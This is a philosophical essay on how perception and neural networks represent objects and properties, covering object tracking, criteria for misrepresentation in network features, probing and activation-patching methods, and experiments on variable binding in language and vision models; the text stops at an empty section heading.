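Psychologists also speak of *object files*, temporary records that the visual system opens for objects and updates as they move or change. The term comes from Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs, who published experiments in 1992 in which letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished before the shapes moved. When a letter then appeared in one of the shapes, people named it faster if it had been in that shape before than if it had been in a different one. The record of the letter seems to have moved with the shape. A file can survive even when most of its contents turn out to be wrong, as when onlookers say that *it* is a bird, then a plane, then Superman.

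An open sentence for a single moment can't capture this. If one formula describes ten items now and another describes ten items a second later, an "x" that occurs in both needn't stand for the same item. To describe what Pylyshyn and Storm's subjects did, we have to keep one variable for each marked item throughout the display. Evans had no reason to provide for this in a formula for a photograph, but nothing in his proposal rules it out.

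A variable that lasts a few seconds is still much less than a name. Suppose ball A rolls behind a post and ball B comes out where ball A should have been. Anna will go on following "it", and her visual system will presumably keep the same file. The variable gets a new value, whereas a name for ball A wouldn't become a name for ball B in this way. The only mistake is that Anna seems to see a single ball throughout. In later experiments, Pylyshyn gave each marked item its own label at the start. At the end, people could often say which items had been marked but were much worse at saying which item had which label, apparently because they had confused marked items with one another.

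Burge can reasonably claim some support from this research. Pylyshyn himself compared his mental fingers to demonstratives such as "that". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge puts great weight on perceptual constancies, such as the capacity to represent a thing as the same while the light it sends to the eye changes. Tracking is good evidence that something in the perceiver has the function of following one object. But if the experimenters had replaced every item with a duplicate before the display began, the subjects would have tracked the duplicates in the same way. The experiments therefore don't show that the object itself is part of the content.

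### Seeing without separate objects

In tracking experiments the items are far enough apart to be seen separately, but in a 2023 book Ned Block draws attention to perception in which the visual system hasn't divided the scene into objects at all. A person whose eyes are covered with halves of a ping-pong ball and lit with an even red light sees red everywhere but no red thing. At the edge of vision, people can see motion without seeing anything distinct that moves. In *crowding*, a letter away from the centre of gaze that someone could easily read by itself becomes part of a jumble when other letters surround it.

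Block's other cases involve the average properties of groups. In an experiment Dan Ariely reported in 2001, people briefly saw a set of circles of various sizes. They were poor at saying whether a particular circle had been in the set, but could judge quite accurately whether a circle was larger or smaller than the set's average.

These cases are a problem for Burge if every perceptual state must single out a particular thing. He could reply that "that" refers to an expanse of red, an episode of motion or a whole group. This may be right, but it makes his claim much weaker, since almost anything a person can see would then count as a particular.

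Evans's variables raise the same difficulty, because his formula has one for each object. With the even red light, the x in "Red(x)" has no obvious value. With the jumble of letters, it isn't clear how many variables the formula should have. No single circle has to be of the average size, so "x is of the average size" may be false of every circle even when the viewer has judged the average correctly. We would need a variable that takes the whole group as its value. Putting a quantifier in front doesn't help, since "there is something that is red" also requires a thing to be red.

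For the red light, we could let places be the values of the variables, so that the content is that it is red here, there and everywhere else in view. Philosophers who think that vision places features at locations would write all visual content this way. Matthen rejects their view because it can't distinguish a moving blue object from a row of lights that change in turn. He prefers a broad notion of an object that includes shadows, shafts of light and volumes of darkness. This notion might cover the red light, but it helps less with the crowded letters, where the viewer can't tell where one thing stops and the next begins.

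## What counts as an error inside a neural network

Philosophers who disagree about whether ball A belongs in the content of Anna's state can start from the fact that something looks red to her, but nobody can start there with a neural network. A photograph doesn't see anything either, but Evans could write "Red(x)" for one because people look at photographs and know what a red patch stands for. People don't read the numbers inside a network this way, so before researchers can say that one of those numbers is wrong, they have to find out what content it has, if it has any.

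### Activations and features

A network that classifies images receives each image as a list of numbers giving the colour and brightness of every pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's *activation*. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces the answer, say "cow" or "no cow". The weights are random at first. During training, a program compares the answers with the correct labels and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answers better. After enough of these changes the answers may be very good, though no person chose any of the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025)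 points out that this situation is odd for a science, because researchers can measure every weight and activation exactly and still not understand how the network gets its answers.

Researchers in *interpretability* look for features inside networks. Early work on image networks suggested that single units responded to simple things such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now think that in larger networks a feature is usually a *direction*, a weighted combination of the activations of many units. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, the direction that adds them has the value 4, and the direction that subtracts the second from the first has the value 2. Either value might vary with some property of the image even though neither unit does alone.

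The word "feature" causes confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a unit or direction inside the network and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the item inside the network the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*. In a newspaper, the ink is the vehicle and the story is the content. Here "feature" always means a vehicle. A researcher can know either the vehicle or the content without knowing the other. She may have located a direction exactly without knowing what it represents, or be sure that a translation program represents the language of its input without knowing where it does so.

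### Harding's three conditions

Many engineers call any activation between input and output a "representation". On that usage every number in the network is a representation, and none of them could be a wrong one. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a notion that can explain mistakes. She imagines that BERT, a language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation may be false, but to find out we would have to know what it is for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly. Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

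- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property, in the statistical sense in which the working detector's display carried information about a ball's colour.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory and not as a definition.

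To test whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher removes it from the activations and sees whether the model's answers get worse. The removal should leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do. Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". The same activations may carry information about which nouns are plural and about the sentence's structure. If an attempt to erase the plural information also damages the structural information, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model was using the plural information.

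Without the condition on misrepresentation, there would be no errors to explain, because information in the statistical sense is never false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes between what someone could learn from a state's causal history, which is always true, and what the state has the function of representing, which may be false. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wears prism glasses that flip the scene and reaches left for something on the right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, because each apparent position still corresponds to one real position. So we can't describe her as seeing things in the wrong place if we mention only information.

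Harding counts an activation pattern as incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. This can happen because the earlier layers have malfunctioned. It can also happen when the earlier layers are working as they always did but the inputs are unlike those in training, much as Anna's visual system was working normally under the rigged lights. Some philosophers refuse to call the second case misrepresentation, because nothing has malfunctioned.

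In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts something close to the conditions on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that correct representation doesn't explain success and misrepresentation doesn't explain failure. A driver whose map of Toronto is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do well if she stays on the highways, and a driver with a perfect map will get lost if she holds it upside down.

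These examples show that a wrong turn doesn't imply an error in the map. They are consistent with Harding's condition, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Yetman relies on that condition himself when he says that the first map is wrong about the smaller streets. His objection that Harding ties each representation to a single task is stronger. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any part of the city to any other. Likewise, the claim that a network represents something should help explain what the network does across a range of tasks.

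Some of the disagreement is about words. Baker and colleagues sort uses of "representation" into three levels: a state that carries information, one that carries useful information in a form the system could use, and one that the system does use. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to place themselves on this scale. Some said that their publications used a less demanding notion than they had in mind when thinking about the subject, and nobody said the reverse. A reader who reads that a network "represents" cows should therefore check whether anyone has shown more than a correlation.

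### Two hundred images

Suppose a network has a feature that is active on every image that shows grass and on no others. Researchers test it on 200 images. Let "x" stand for the image, so that "Cow(x)" means that x shows a cow and "Grass(x)" means that x shows grass. When the feature is inactive, we take it to represent that the property is absent.

| | Number of images | Feature | Read as Cow(x) | Read as Grass(x) |
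|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90 | Active | Right | Right |
| Cow elsewhere | 10 | Inactive | Wrong | Right |
| Grass without a cow | 10 | Active | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 90 | Inactive | Right | Right |

The feature is right on 180 of the 200 images if we treat it as a cow detector, and on all 200 if we treat it as a grass detector. Its activations are the same in both cases. We can't count how often it is right until we have decided what its content is, so we can't use that count to choose between the two interpretations.

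If a feature's content is always whatever gives the best score, no feature is ever wrong. Here that content is grass, but suppose the feature is also active on the next image, which shows a green carpet. Read as Grass(x), it is now right on 200 out of 201 images, while read as "x shows grass or a green carpet", it is right on all 201. We can remove any later mismatch by adding another "or". Baker and colleagues describe the same problem with people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a region of the brain responds to both faces and outlets, an account based on information alone implies that the region correctly represents the presence of a face or an outlet.

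Real networks take similar shortcuts. Yetman discusses a 2019 finding that BERT, when asked whether one sentence follows from another, often relied on whether it used only words from the other. By that test, "the actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the actor". If some activation in BERT causes these answers, it may be an often mistaken sign that one sentence follows from another, or a reliable sign that one uses only words from the other.

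The example also shows why people confuse three kinds of accuracy. Suppose the network's task is to say whether there is a cow, and it answers "cow" whenever the feature is active. Then the network's *score on its task* is 180 out of 200. The *accuracy of the feature*, read as Cow(x), is the same, and so is the *success of a probe* trained to predict from this feature whether there is a cow.

Changing other parts of the network can change its score on the task without changing how accurately the grass feature detects grass. If we add a second feature that responds to horns and legs, and the last layer weighs the two so that the network correctly classifies 18 of the 20 images it used to get wrong, its score rises from 180 to 198 out of 200. The grass feature is still active on exactly the same images, and a probe that reads only that feature still scores 180. If we instead reverse the weights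 in the last layer of the original network, so that it answers "cow" only when the grass feature is inactive, its score falls to 20, but the feature still correctly indicates whether grass is present in every image.

Evans's mechanism accuracy corresponds to the accuracy of the feature. The mechanism is the part of the network that leads from the pixels to the feature. Its input on each occasion is the image, and it was accurate on 180 of the 200 occasions. (Whether the source object is the image or the cow in the field is a further question.) If the network's answers have contents, as "cow" does, we can treat the whole network as the mechanism, and its score on the task is then also a kind of mechanism accuracy. But the score of a network trained to win games isn't, because a win isn't a content that an input could satisfy.

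The probe's success measures how well an outsider can recover a property from a state, and nothing in Evans corresponds to it. A clerk at a police station might learn that nervous witnesses write in small letters, and use this to predict from any report whether its author was nervous. His success would not depend on whether the reports were accurate, and none of them would have to be about nervousness.

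### What a probe can find

To make a probe, researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the activations and train a small model to predict the labels from the activations. They then test the probe on inputs that weren't used in training. Harding counts a probe as successful if its average *loss* on these inputs is low enough. The loss for one input, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss.

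In the cow example, the best probe using this feature assigns a cow a probability of 0.9 when the feature is active and 0.1 when it is inactive. The loss is about 0.15 bits for each of the 180 images where the feature correctly indicates whether there is a cow, and about 3.32 bits for each of the other 20, so the average is 0.47 bits. Half the images show cows, so without the feature the average loss would be 1 bit. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information that the feature carries about cows. Probes provide evidence for Harding's condition on information in this way, because activations must carry at least as much information as any probe extracts from them.

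The same feature carries a full bit about grass. A feature active on exactly the images without grass would also carry a full bit, so we can't tell from the amount of information whether activity means that grass is present or absent.

A probe can also succeed because it does too much of the computation itself. Baker and colleagues point out that a complicated enough decoder could work out which object a person is looking at from the signals leaving the retina, although the brain needs many further stages to do so. Researchers therefore usually choose small probes that only add up weighted activations, assuming that the rest of the network could easily do the same. Such a probe may miss information that is present in a form it can't read, and even when it finds the information, the network may not use it, though it probably could.

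The hardest problem is that a probe may respond to something that only correlates with the property in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from the language model LLaMA as it processed them. According to Yetman, the probes were right between 72.2% and 97.3% of the time. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. A probe that did worse than chance on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" was presumably responding to something that the negated sentences share with the originals, and that usually accompanies truth only in sentences without "not".

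Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found representations of truth. Someone could insist that they had, and that LLaMA misrepresents negated sentences. This is the same choice as between Cow(x) and Grass(x), and the probe's percentages can't settle it either. The negated sentences do help, because they show a pattern in the errors. If a feature goes wrong on exactly the sentences where truth and some simpler property differ, the simpler property explains all of its behaviour, and truth explains only the part where the two agree.

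### Training and use

The grass feature might still have the content Cow(x). Training rewarded answers about cows, and the feature is there because it improved those answers. On this view, the feature is wrong about 20 of the images, much as a smoke alarm is wrong when it responds to toast. Nicholas Shea has developed a theory of this type, in which contents depend on *task functions*, things a system does robustly because learning or selection has stabilised them.

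Training explains the feature equally well under either description. The feature improved the answers because it indicated cows, and it indicated cows because it responded to grass and most of the grass had cows on it. Biologists have had the same argument about frogs for decades. A frog has cells that respond to small dark moving spots and cause it to snap at them, and Baker and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether these cells represent frog food or small moving objects. The answer also depends on how we describe the task. If a rat's task is to get through a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant, but if its task is to find food, the texture may matter, since the rat could climb a rough wall.

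Dretske tried to avoid this by separating a learning period from what comes after. A state gets its content from the information it carries during learning, and errors are possible only later, when the state occurs without what it used to indicate. Since he requires a probability of 1 for carrying information, the feature can't have acquired the content Cow(x) from images like these 200, because one in ten images with grass had no cow. It could have acquired Grass(x), and responding to the green carpet would then be an error. But if someone had shown the network a green carpet during training, the feature would presumably have been active then too. So even during learning it may have carried only the information that there was grass or a green carpet, and it is hard to see why it should matter that no carpet happened to turn up. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026)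 treats Dretske's difficulty with the learning period as one case of a general gap between carrying information and representing.

Language models raise a more practical problem, because developers train them in several stages. Harding observes that a model may first learn to predict text and then be trained further with a different measure of success, and that people use it for many tasks it wasn't trained for. If function fixes content, it isn't obvious which of these stages gives a feature its function. She avoids the question by letting the researcher stipulate a task, which is reasonable for her purposes but makes the content relative to the researcher's choice.

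We could also look at how the rest of the network uses the feature. In the original network, the last layer turns an active feature into the answer "cow", which might suggest that the content is Cow(x). But suppose the network also uses the feature to answer questions about lawns. Then either the feature has two contents, and is wrong about empty fields for one purpose and right for the other, or its content is Grass(x) and the error occurs later, in the step from grass to "cow". The second option seems better. Yetman's point about the map of Toronto also supports it, since Grass(x) helps explain the answers to both kinds of question.

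The diagnosis affects how an engineer would repair the network. If she thinks the feature misrepresents cows, she will change the weights that lead to it until it responds to cows and ignores grass, which would ruin the network's answers about lawns. If she thinks the feature represents grass correctly and the error is in how the last layer uses it, she will leave the feature alone and make the answer "cow" depend on something else as well.

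How later layers use a feature can't fully determine its content, though. If a feature's content were whatever the later layers treated it as, those layers could never misuse it. We then couldn't say that the reversed network answers "cow" in the absence of grass because its last layer uses the feature the wrong way round. And if the network only ever has to answer the question about cows, its behaviour on the 200 images is the same whether the mistake occurs before the feature or after it.

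### Moving activations from one run to another

Researchers can change one activation in a network and leave all the others alone, which they can hardly ever do in a brain. Neuroscientists have cruder methods, such as electrically stimulating the fusiform face area, which makes people seem to see faces. Damage to the same area impairs people's ability to recognise faces. In a network, the obvious experiment is to activate the grass feature while the input is an empty beach. If the network then answers "cow", the feature affects the answer. But we should expect this result whether the feature represents cows, or represents grass and the network infers cows from grass. The experiment therefore can't tell us which it represents, because an intervention can only decide between contents that would lead to different results.

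*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a puzzle that allows a sharper test. Psychologists have given versions of it to infants, apes and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the members match in both pairs or in neither. One way to solve it is to check each pair and then compare the results. If the first pair are shapes and the second are faces, a child who does this has one state with the content that the two shapes are the same, and another with the content that the two faces have the same expression.

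Geiger and colleagues hand-build a small network that works this way. In a simplified version, the input for each face is 1 if it smiles and 0 if it frowns. Two units compare the faces. One subtracts the second number from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with 0. Both units output 0 if the expressions match, and one outputs 1 if they don't. Two more units do the same for the shapes. The network outputs "yes" if the face units and the shape units have the same total, and "no" otherwise.

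To find out what the face units represent, we can run the network on one set of pictures, replace the activations of its face units with those from a run on a different set, and let the last layer finish the calculation. This is an *interchange intervention*, which many researchers call activation patching. In each of these three trials the original pictures show two smiling faces:

| Original shapes | Faces in the other run | Answer before the change | Answer after it |
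|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | A smile and a frown | Yes | No |
| Alike | Two frowns | Yes | Yes |
| Different | A smile and a frown | No | Yes |

When the activations come from a smile and a frown, the network gives the answer that would be correct if the faces differed. When they come from two frowns, the answer doesn't change, so the units don't represent that both faces smile. The units also don't just represent that the answer is "yes", because the activations from a smile and a frown turn a "yes" into a "no" when the shapes are alike and a "no" into a "yes" when they aren't. In the first and third trials, the units also meet Harding's condition on misrepresentation, because the faces shown to the network match but the units are in the state they normally have when faces don't.

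In 2024 Geiger and others looked for the same three steps in a network that had learned the puzzle by training, and found no way to assign them to separate groups of units. They found the steps when they rotated the axes along which they measured the activations, so that each vehicle was a direction running through many units. Changes along those directions had the effects expected from the three-step procedure. This is good evidence that the trained network reaches its answers by making the two comparisons.

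One limit of interventions of this sort is that they take the contents of the inputs for granted. If the 1s and 0s had encoded whether people were wearing hats, every result in the table would have been the same, but the units would have represented that two people were alike in whether they wore hats. The test shows that the units stand for a match between two inputs, but something outside the network has to determine what those inputs stand for.

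Results also depend on which changes count as fair. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether the shapes match, then computes the answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it checks the faces. But anyone who knows the answer and whether the shapes match can deduce whether the faces match, and someone who is allowed to rewire the circuit as well as set its values can reproduce every effect that changing a face-checking part would have had. If rewiring is allowed, the circuit represents whether the faces have the same expression, though the vehicle of that representation isn't any set of values in the circuit. A rotation is a much smaller change, but researchers don't agree on which changes to allow.

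Even a clean result leaves the problem of the green carpet. Suppose a trained network follows the three steps except for one pair of faces. These faces differ, but they put the network in the state it is normally in when faces match. We would like to say that it misrepresents them as having the same expression, and that this is why it gives the wrong answer. But another procedure fits the network perfectly, in which the second step is to check whether the faces match *or are that particular pair*. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly speaking carries out this other procedure, so it makes no mistake about the faces. Geiger and colleagues conclude that such errors are possible only if we sometimes have reason to prefer a description that fits less well.

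They suggest two reasons to prefer a less accurate description. The first is that it may be simpler, and so better predict what the network will do with new inputs. This favours Grass(x) over "grass or a green carpet". It also favours Grass(x) over Cow(x), which is no simpler and fits worse. The second is that a larger system may treat certain outputs as mistakes and correct them, in which case the description that leaves out those outputs is an ideal towards which the network moves. Whether this supports Cow(x) depends on what the corrections change. If further training alters the weights that lead to the feature until it is active for cows on beaches and inactive for empty fields, the feature was plausibly coming to represent cows. But the same training could instead leave the feature responding to grass and reduce its influence on the answer.

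## Whether networks represent which properties belong to which object

A feature for grass has at most a simple content, such as "x shows grass", where x is the whole image. Evans's formula for the photograph is more complex, and a bare list of its predicates would also fit a yellow ball on a red square. If a network has one feature for each of "red", "ball", "yellow" and "square", and another for one thing being on top of another, both scenes activate all five. Only the variables separate the two open sentences:

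Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Yellow(y) ∧ Square(y) ∧ OnTopOf(x, y)

Yellow(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Red(y) ∧ Square(y) ∧ OnTopOf(x, y)

A researcher could find all five features and correctly identify what each represents without knowing whether any state of the network has the content of either sentence. She would still have to find out whether the network represents which properties belong to the same object, which is called *binding*.

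Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a list of a scene's features leaves out. In their terms, a scene's *feature code* lists the properties in it, and its *object code* lists the objects, each as a combination of properties. Their test images use eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 combinations. Each image has six of the colours and six of the shapes, and contains 18 of their 36 possible combinations.

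Suppose someone knows exactly which colours and shapes are in an image, and guesses that all 36 combinations of them are present. She is right about the 18 that are present and the 28 that the missing colours and shapes rule out, or 46 of the 64 possible combinations. Someone who never saw the image and guessed that it was empty would also be right about 46. The uncertainty about the object code is 39.9 bits, and knowing the feature code removes only 7.0 bits.

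An object code still isn't an open sentence. It doesn't give relations between objects, and it can't list two objects with exactly the same properties, so Huang and colleagues assume that there are none and that location will usually distinguish lookalikes. (Evans's notation needs some care here too. "Red(x) and Ball(x) and Red(y) and Ball(y)" is true of a single red ball if both variables have it as their value, so a formula for two balls has to add that x is not y.)

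### Scene graphs

Computer-vision researchers make the variables explicit in a *scene graph*, which has a node for each object in an image. Labels on the node give the object's kind and properties, and labelled arrows between nodes give relations. In a graph of Evans's photograph, node 1 has the labels "ball" and "red", node 2 has the labels "square" and "yellow", and an arrow labelled "on top of" runs from node 1 to node 2.

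We turn the graph into an open sentence by giving each node a variable, writing a one-place predicate for each label and a two-place predicate for each arrow, and joining the predicates with "and". The numbers on the nodes are arbitrary, so exchanging 1 and 2 throughout doesn't change the graph's content, just as exchanging "x" and "y" throughout doesn't change the content of Evans's formula.

Annotators often draw a box around the part of the image that each node corresponds to. The boxes pair the variables with things in the picture. Under Evans's definition of "of", we had to work out that pairing from how the camera made the print. The boxes also affect how we score a program. Suppose a program is given the image of the red ball on the yellow square and outputs a graph of a yellow ball on a red square. If we check only whether each label applies to something in the image, all five are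 right. If we compare the graph with the image box by box, the two shapes and the relation are right but both colours are wrong.

A scene graph has the form of Evans's sentence. But a program that outputs one might put it together only at the last step, so we can't conclude that the program's earlier states have contents of that form.

### Concepts and propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers raises the same problem for language models. He distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its attitudes to propositions, such as a belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. He points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

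His example depends on the word "don't", which might have a feature of its own. Binding is harder to recover by adding features, because "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same concepts.

Researchers often look for concepts in a network with a *sparse auto-encoder*, a small network that learns to re-express a larger network's activations using a long list of units, nearly all inactive at any moment. In 2024 researchers applied one with 34 million units to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 units were active at a time, and just under half of all the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Some appear to stand for a particular place or person, such as Rwanda or Rosalind Franklin, and others for something general, such as sadness. Chalmers thinks some units may correspond to whole propositions and some to attitudes such as uncertainty.

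So a log of active units would list very different items without recording how they combine. Units for whole propositions can't supply this information in general. A thousand things and a thousand properties already give a million propositions of the form "a is F", and Chalmers rules out a separate unit for every proposition. Something has to combine *Australia* and *hot* into *Australia is hot*. He suggests that research on binding may help to explain how, but expects this to take a long time.

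### Tags in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. Nothing in training determines where Bob lives, so the model has to connect each name with its country as it processes the text.

A language model has a set of activations for each *token* (a word or part of a word). Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the activations at each name and country are a sum of two parts. One part represents the word. The other is a *binding identifier*, a sort of tag that marks the word as belonging to a particular pair:

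- Alice: (Alice) + (name tag 1)
- France: (France) + (country tag 1)
- Bob: (Bob) + (name tag 2)
- Thailand: (Thailand) + (country tag 2)

To answer the question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag has the same number as his.

If this is right, swapping the two tags should make the model answer as though Bob lived in France, even though the words stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the first name over many texts with different names, did the same for the second name, and subtracted one average from the other. The parts of the activations that represent the words should roughly cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. They could then swap Alice's and Bob's tags by adding this difference to the activations at one name and subtracting it from those at the other. The table gives the results for a version of the model LLaMA with about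 30 billion weights, counting an answer as correct if it fits the original text.

| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Changes of the same size in random directions had almost no effect.

If the model had only registered which words occurred together in the text, it would have had to guess from the start. The last row is the best evidence that the tags work like variables. Exchanging both pairs of tags is like exchanging "x" and "y" throughout a formula, which doesn't change its content. If the tags represented properties, as features for red and yellow do, exchanging them throughout should have changed the content.

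The tags might still have been positions in the text, with each name matched to the nearest country. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the signals that tell the model where each token is, so that Alice's and Bob's activations swapped positions. The answers hardly changed. They also used tags from other tasks in texts about three people, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 30% with no tags. So a tag isn't specific to people and countries, much as the variable "x" can go with any predicate.

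The tags are less flexible than letters in other ways. When Feng and Steinhardt made two of them too similar, accuracy fell to about 50%. They also found a question-answering task for which the model uses a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in tests of nine models on ten binding tasks, retrieval by position worked for things near the beginning or end of the text but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with other signals, at least one of which depends on the words themselves. These results are compatible with the experiment in which Alice and Bob changed places, because that experiment moved the activations after the model had assigned the tags. A tag could work like a variable once assigned and still come from the order in which the text introduced the pairs.

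### Reading sentences out of a model

Researchers can use the tags to try to recover whole propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used texts about two people, each with a country, a favourite food and a job. They used ordinary probes to pick out the names, countries, foods and jobs from the activations, then measured how well tokens' tags matched to assign each country, food and job to one of the names. They looked for the part of the activations that carries the tags by making the tags of two pairs equal and searching for the directions in which small changes would restore the right answers, and found that 50 dimensions out of 5,120 were enough.

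These *propositional probes* recovered all six facts from 97% of texts written to a simple template, 55% of short stories in which another language model had rewritten the facts, and 26% of Spanish translations of those stories. Many of the failed attempts were nearly correct. Feng and colleagues also measured the overlap between the probes' list of facts and the correct list, dividing the number of facts in both lists by the number in at least one. This score was 0.99 for the templates, 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the translations.

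When they replaced the fifty dimensions with fifty random ones, the probes for names, countries, foods and jobs still worked almost perfectly on the templates, but the combined method never got all six facts right and its score fell to 0.33. Getting three facts right gives that score, because three facts are then in both lists and nine are in at least one. So the method could still identify the features, but without binding information it did about as well as guessing who lived where.

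The probes can also help locate an error. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers scored 0, but the probes still scored 0.68, which suggests that much of the binding was right and the mistakes came later. In another test they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text, and again the probes were right when the answers were wrong. This is less surprising, because a model has to represent who lives where to follow the instruction. A third test used texts that contradicted stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so part of the error seems to have been in the binding itself.

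Lengthening the text between a name and its country did not affect the probes, which is further evidence against matching by distance. Both the probes and the model were partly sensitive to the order of the names and countries.

None of this shows that a network can represent OnTopOf(x, y) as different from OnTopOf(y, x). "Lives in" also relates two things, but the person and the country can't be confused, and Feng and colleagues infer the relation from the kind of word they find. They leave the representation of roles to future work. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* described probes for relations between two things in 2021, but the researchers supplied a complete proposition, such as that the chest contains the key, and the probe only classified it as true or false. A better test would use two boxes, either of which could be inside the other. If researchers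 could swap whatever in the network marks the outer box and the inner one, without changing the boxes' represented colours or other properties, the model should report the boxes the other way round.

A variable should also keep its value while an object's properties change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests models on texts in which the contents of several boxes change. Probes of the activations at the last token did not consistently find a record of what was in every box. A model may still work out the contents of one box when asked about it, but these results provide little evidence that it maintains an up-to-date formula for the whole scene.

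### Which patches belong together

In an image, the network also has to separate one object from another. A *vision transformer* divides an image into a grid of square patches, and each layer has activations for every patch. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from the activations of two patches whether the patches belong to the same object. Most pairs don't, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe was right 90.2% of the time for DINOv2-Large, a network that learned from images without labels. The figure was 82.9% for CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and 76.3% for MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches. Object binding therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained.

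A probe could judge many pairs of patches correctly just by recognising kinds of object, such as by grouping any car with any other car. Li and colleagues therefore made an image of two identical red cars, another red car of a different make and a red boat. In the middle layers the probe increasingly picked out the individual car that a patch belonged to, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. They suggest that the network uses location to tell similar objects apart and then discards that information, which would mean that the middle layers have position tags.

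To test whether the network uses information about which patches of an image belong to the same object, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the activations that the probe reads among the patches. This lowered a newly trained output layer's score for outlining individual objects from 35.1 to 28.2 out of 100. Adding the correct groupings raised it to 37.0. They don't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance, and the shuffling may have damaged other information too.

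Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives reasons to doubt that the probe detects anything like a shared variable. In DINOv3, a later network in the same family, the average probability that the probe assigned to two patches being from the same large object fell from 0.74 for close patches to 0.50 for the most distant ones. But the "x" at one end of a formula is the same variable as the "x" at the other end, however long the formula is. (Links between neighbouring patches could still hold a large object together, if later layers followed them from patch to patch.)

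Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. The gap remained when he compared only patches at similar distances. This result looks like a mixture of position and kind, and is at most weak evidence for variables. Researchers could run a sharper experiment, modeled on Feng and Steinhardt's, by swapping the supposed tags of a few patches on two identical cars and checking whether the network then assigns one car's wheel to the other.

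### Colours and shapes

Grouping patches is not enough to represent that the ball is red. Huang and colleagues used their coloured shapes to test whether DINOv2-Large represents which colour goes with which shape. The network has a *summary token* as well as the patches, and the token's activations represent the image as a whole. Their best probe recovered 48.5% of the 39.9 bits about which combinations were present from the summary token, compared with 92.2% from the patches. The patch probe learned where to read each combination from, and when the combination was present, it nearly always read from the right object. An object's colour and shape are therefore available together at one place, as we would expect if position binds them.

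The summary token has no separate places for different objects. A probe that only adds up weighted activations recovered almost nothing beyond the list of features. Probes that multiply activations together did much better, even when Huang and colleagues forced them to build each combination from a colour part and a shape part. This suggests a code for combinations, with one pattern for "red square" and another for "yellow ball". Such a code can distinguish Evans's photograph from the one with the colours exchanged, even though it contains no variables. A network's ability to tell the two photographs apart therefore doesn't show that it has variables.

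Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what a probe can recover, and that the network may not use it.

### When models exchange properties

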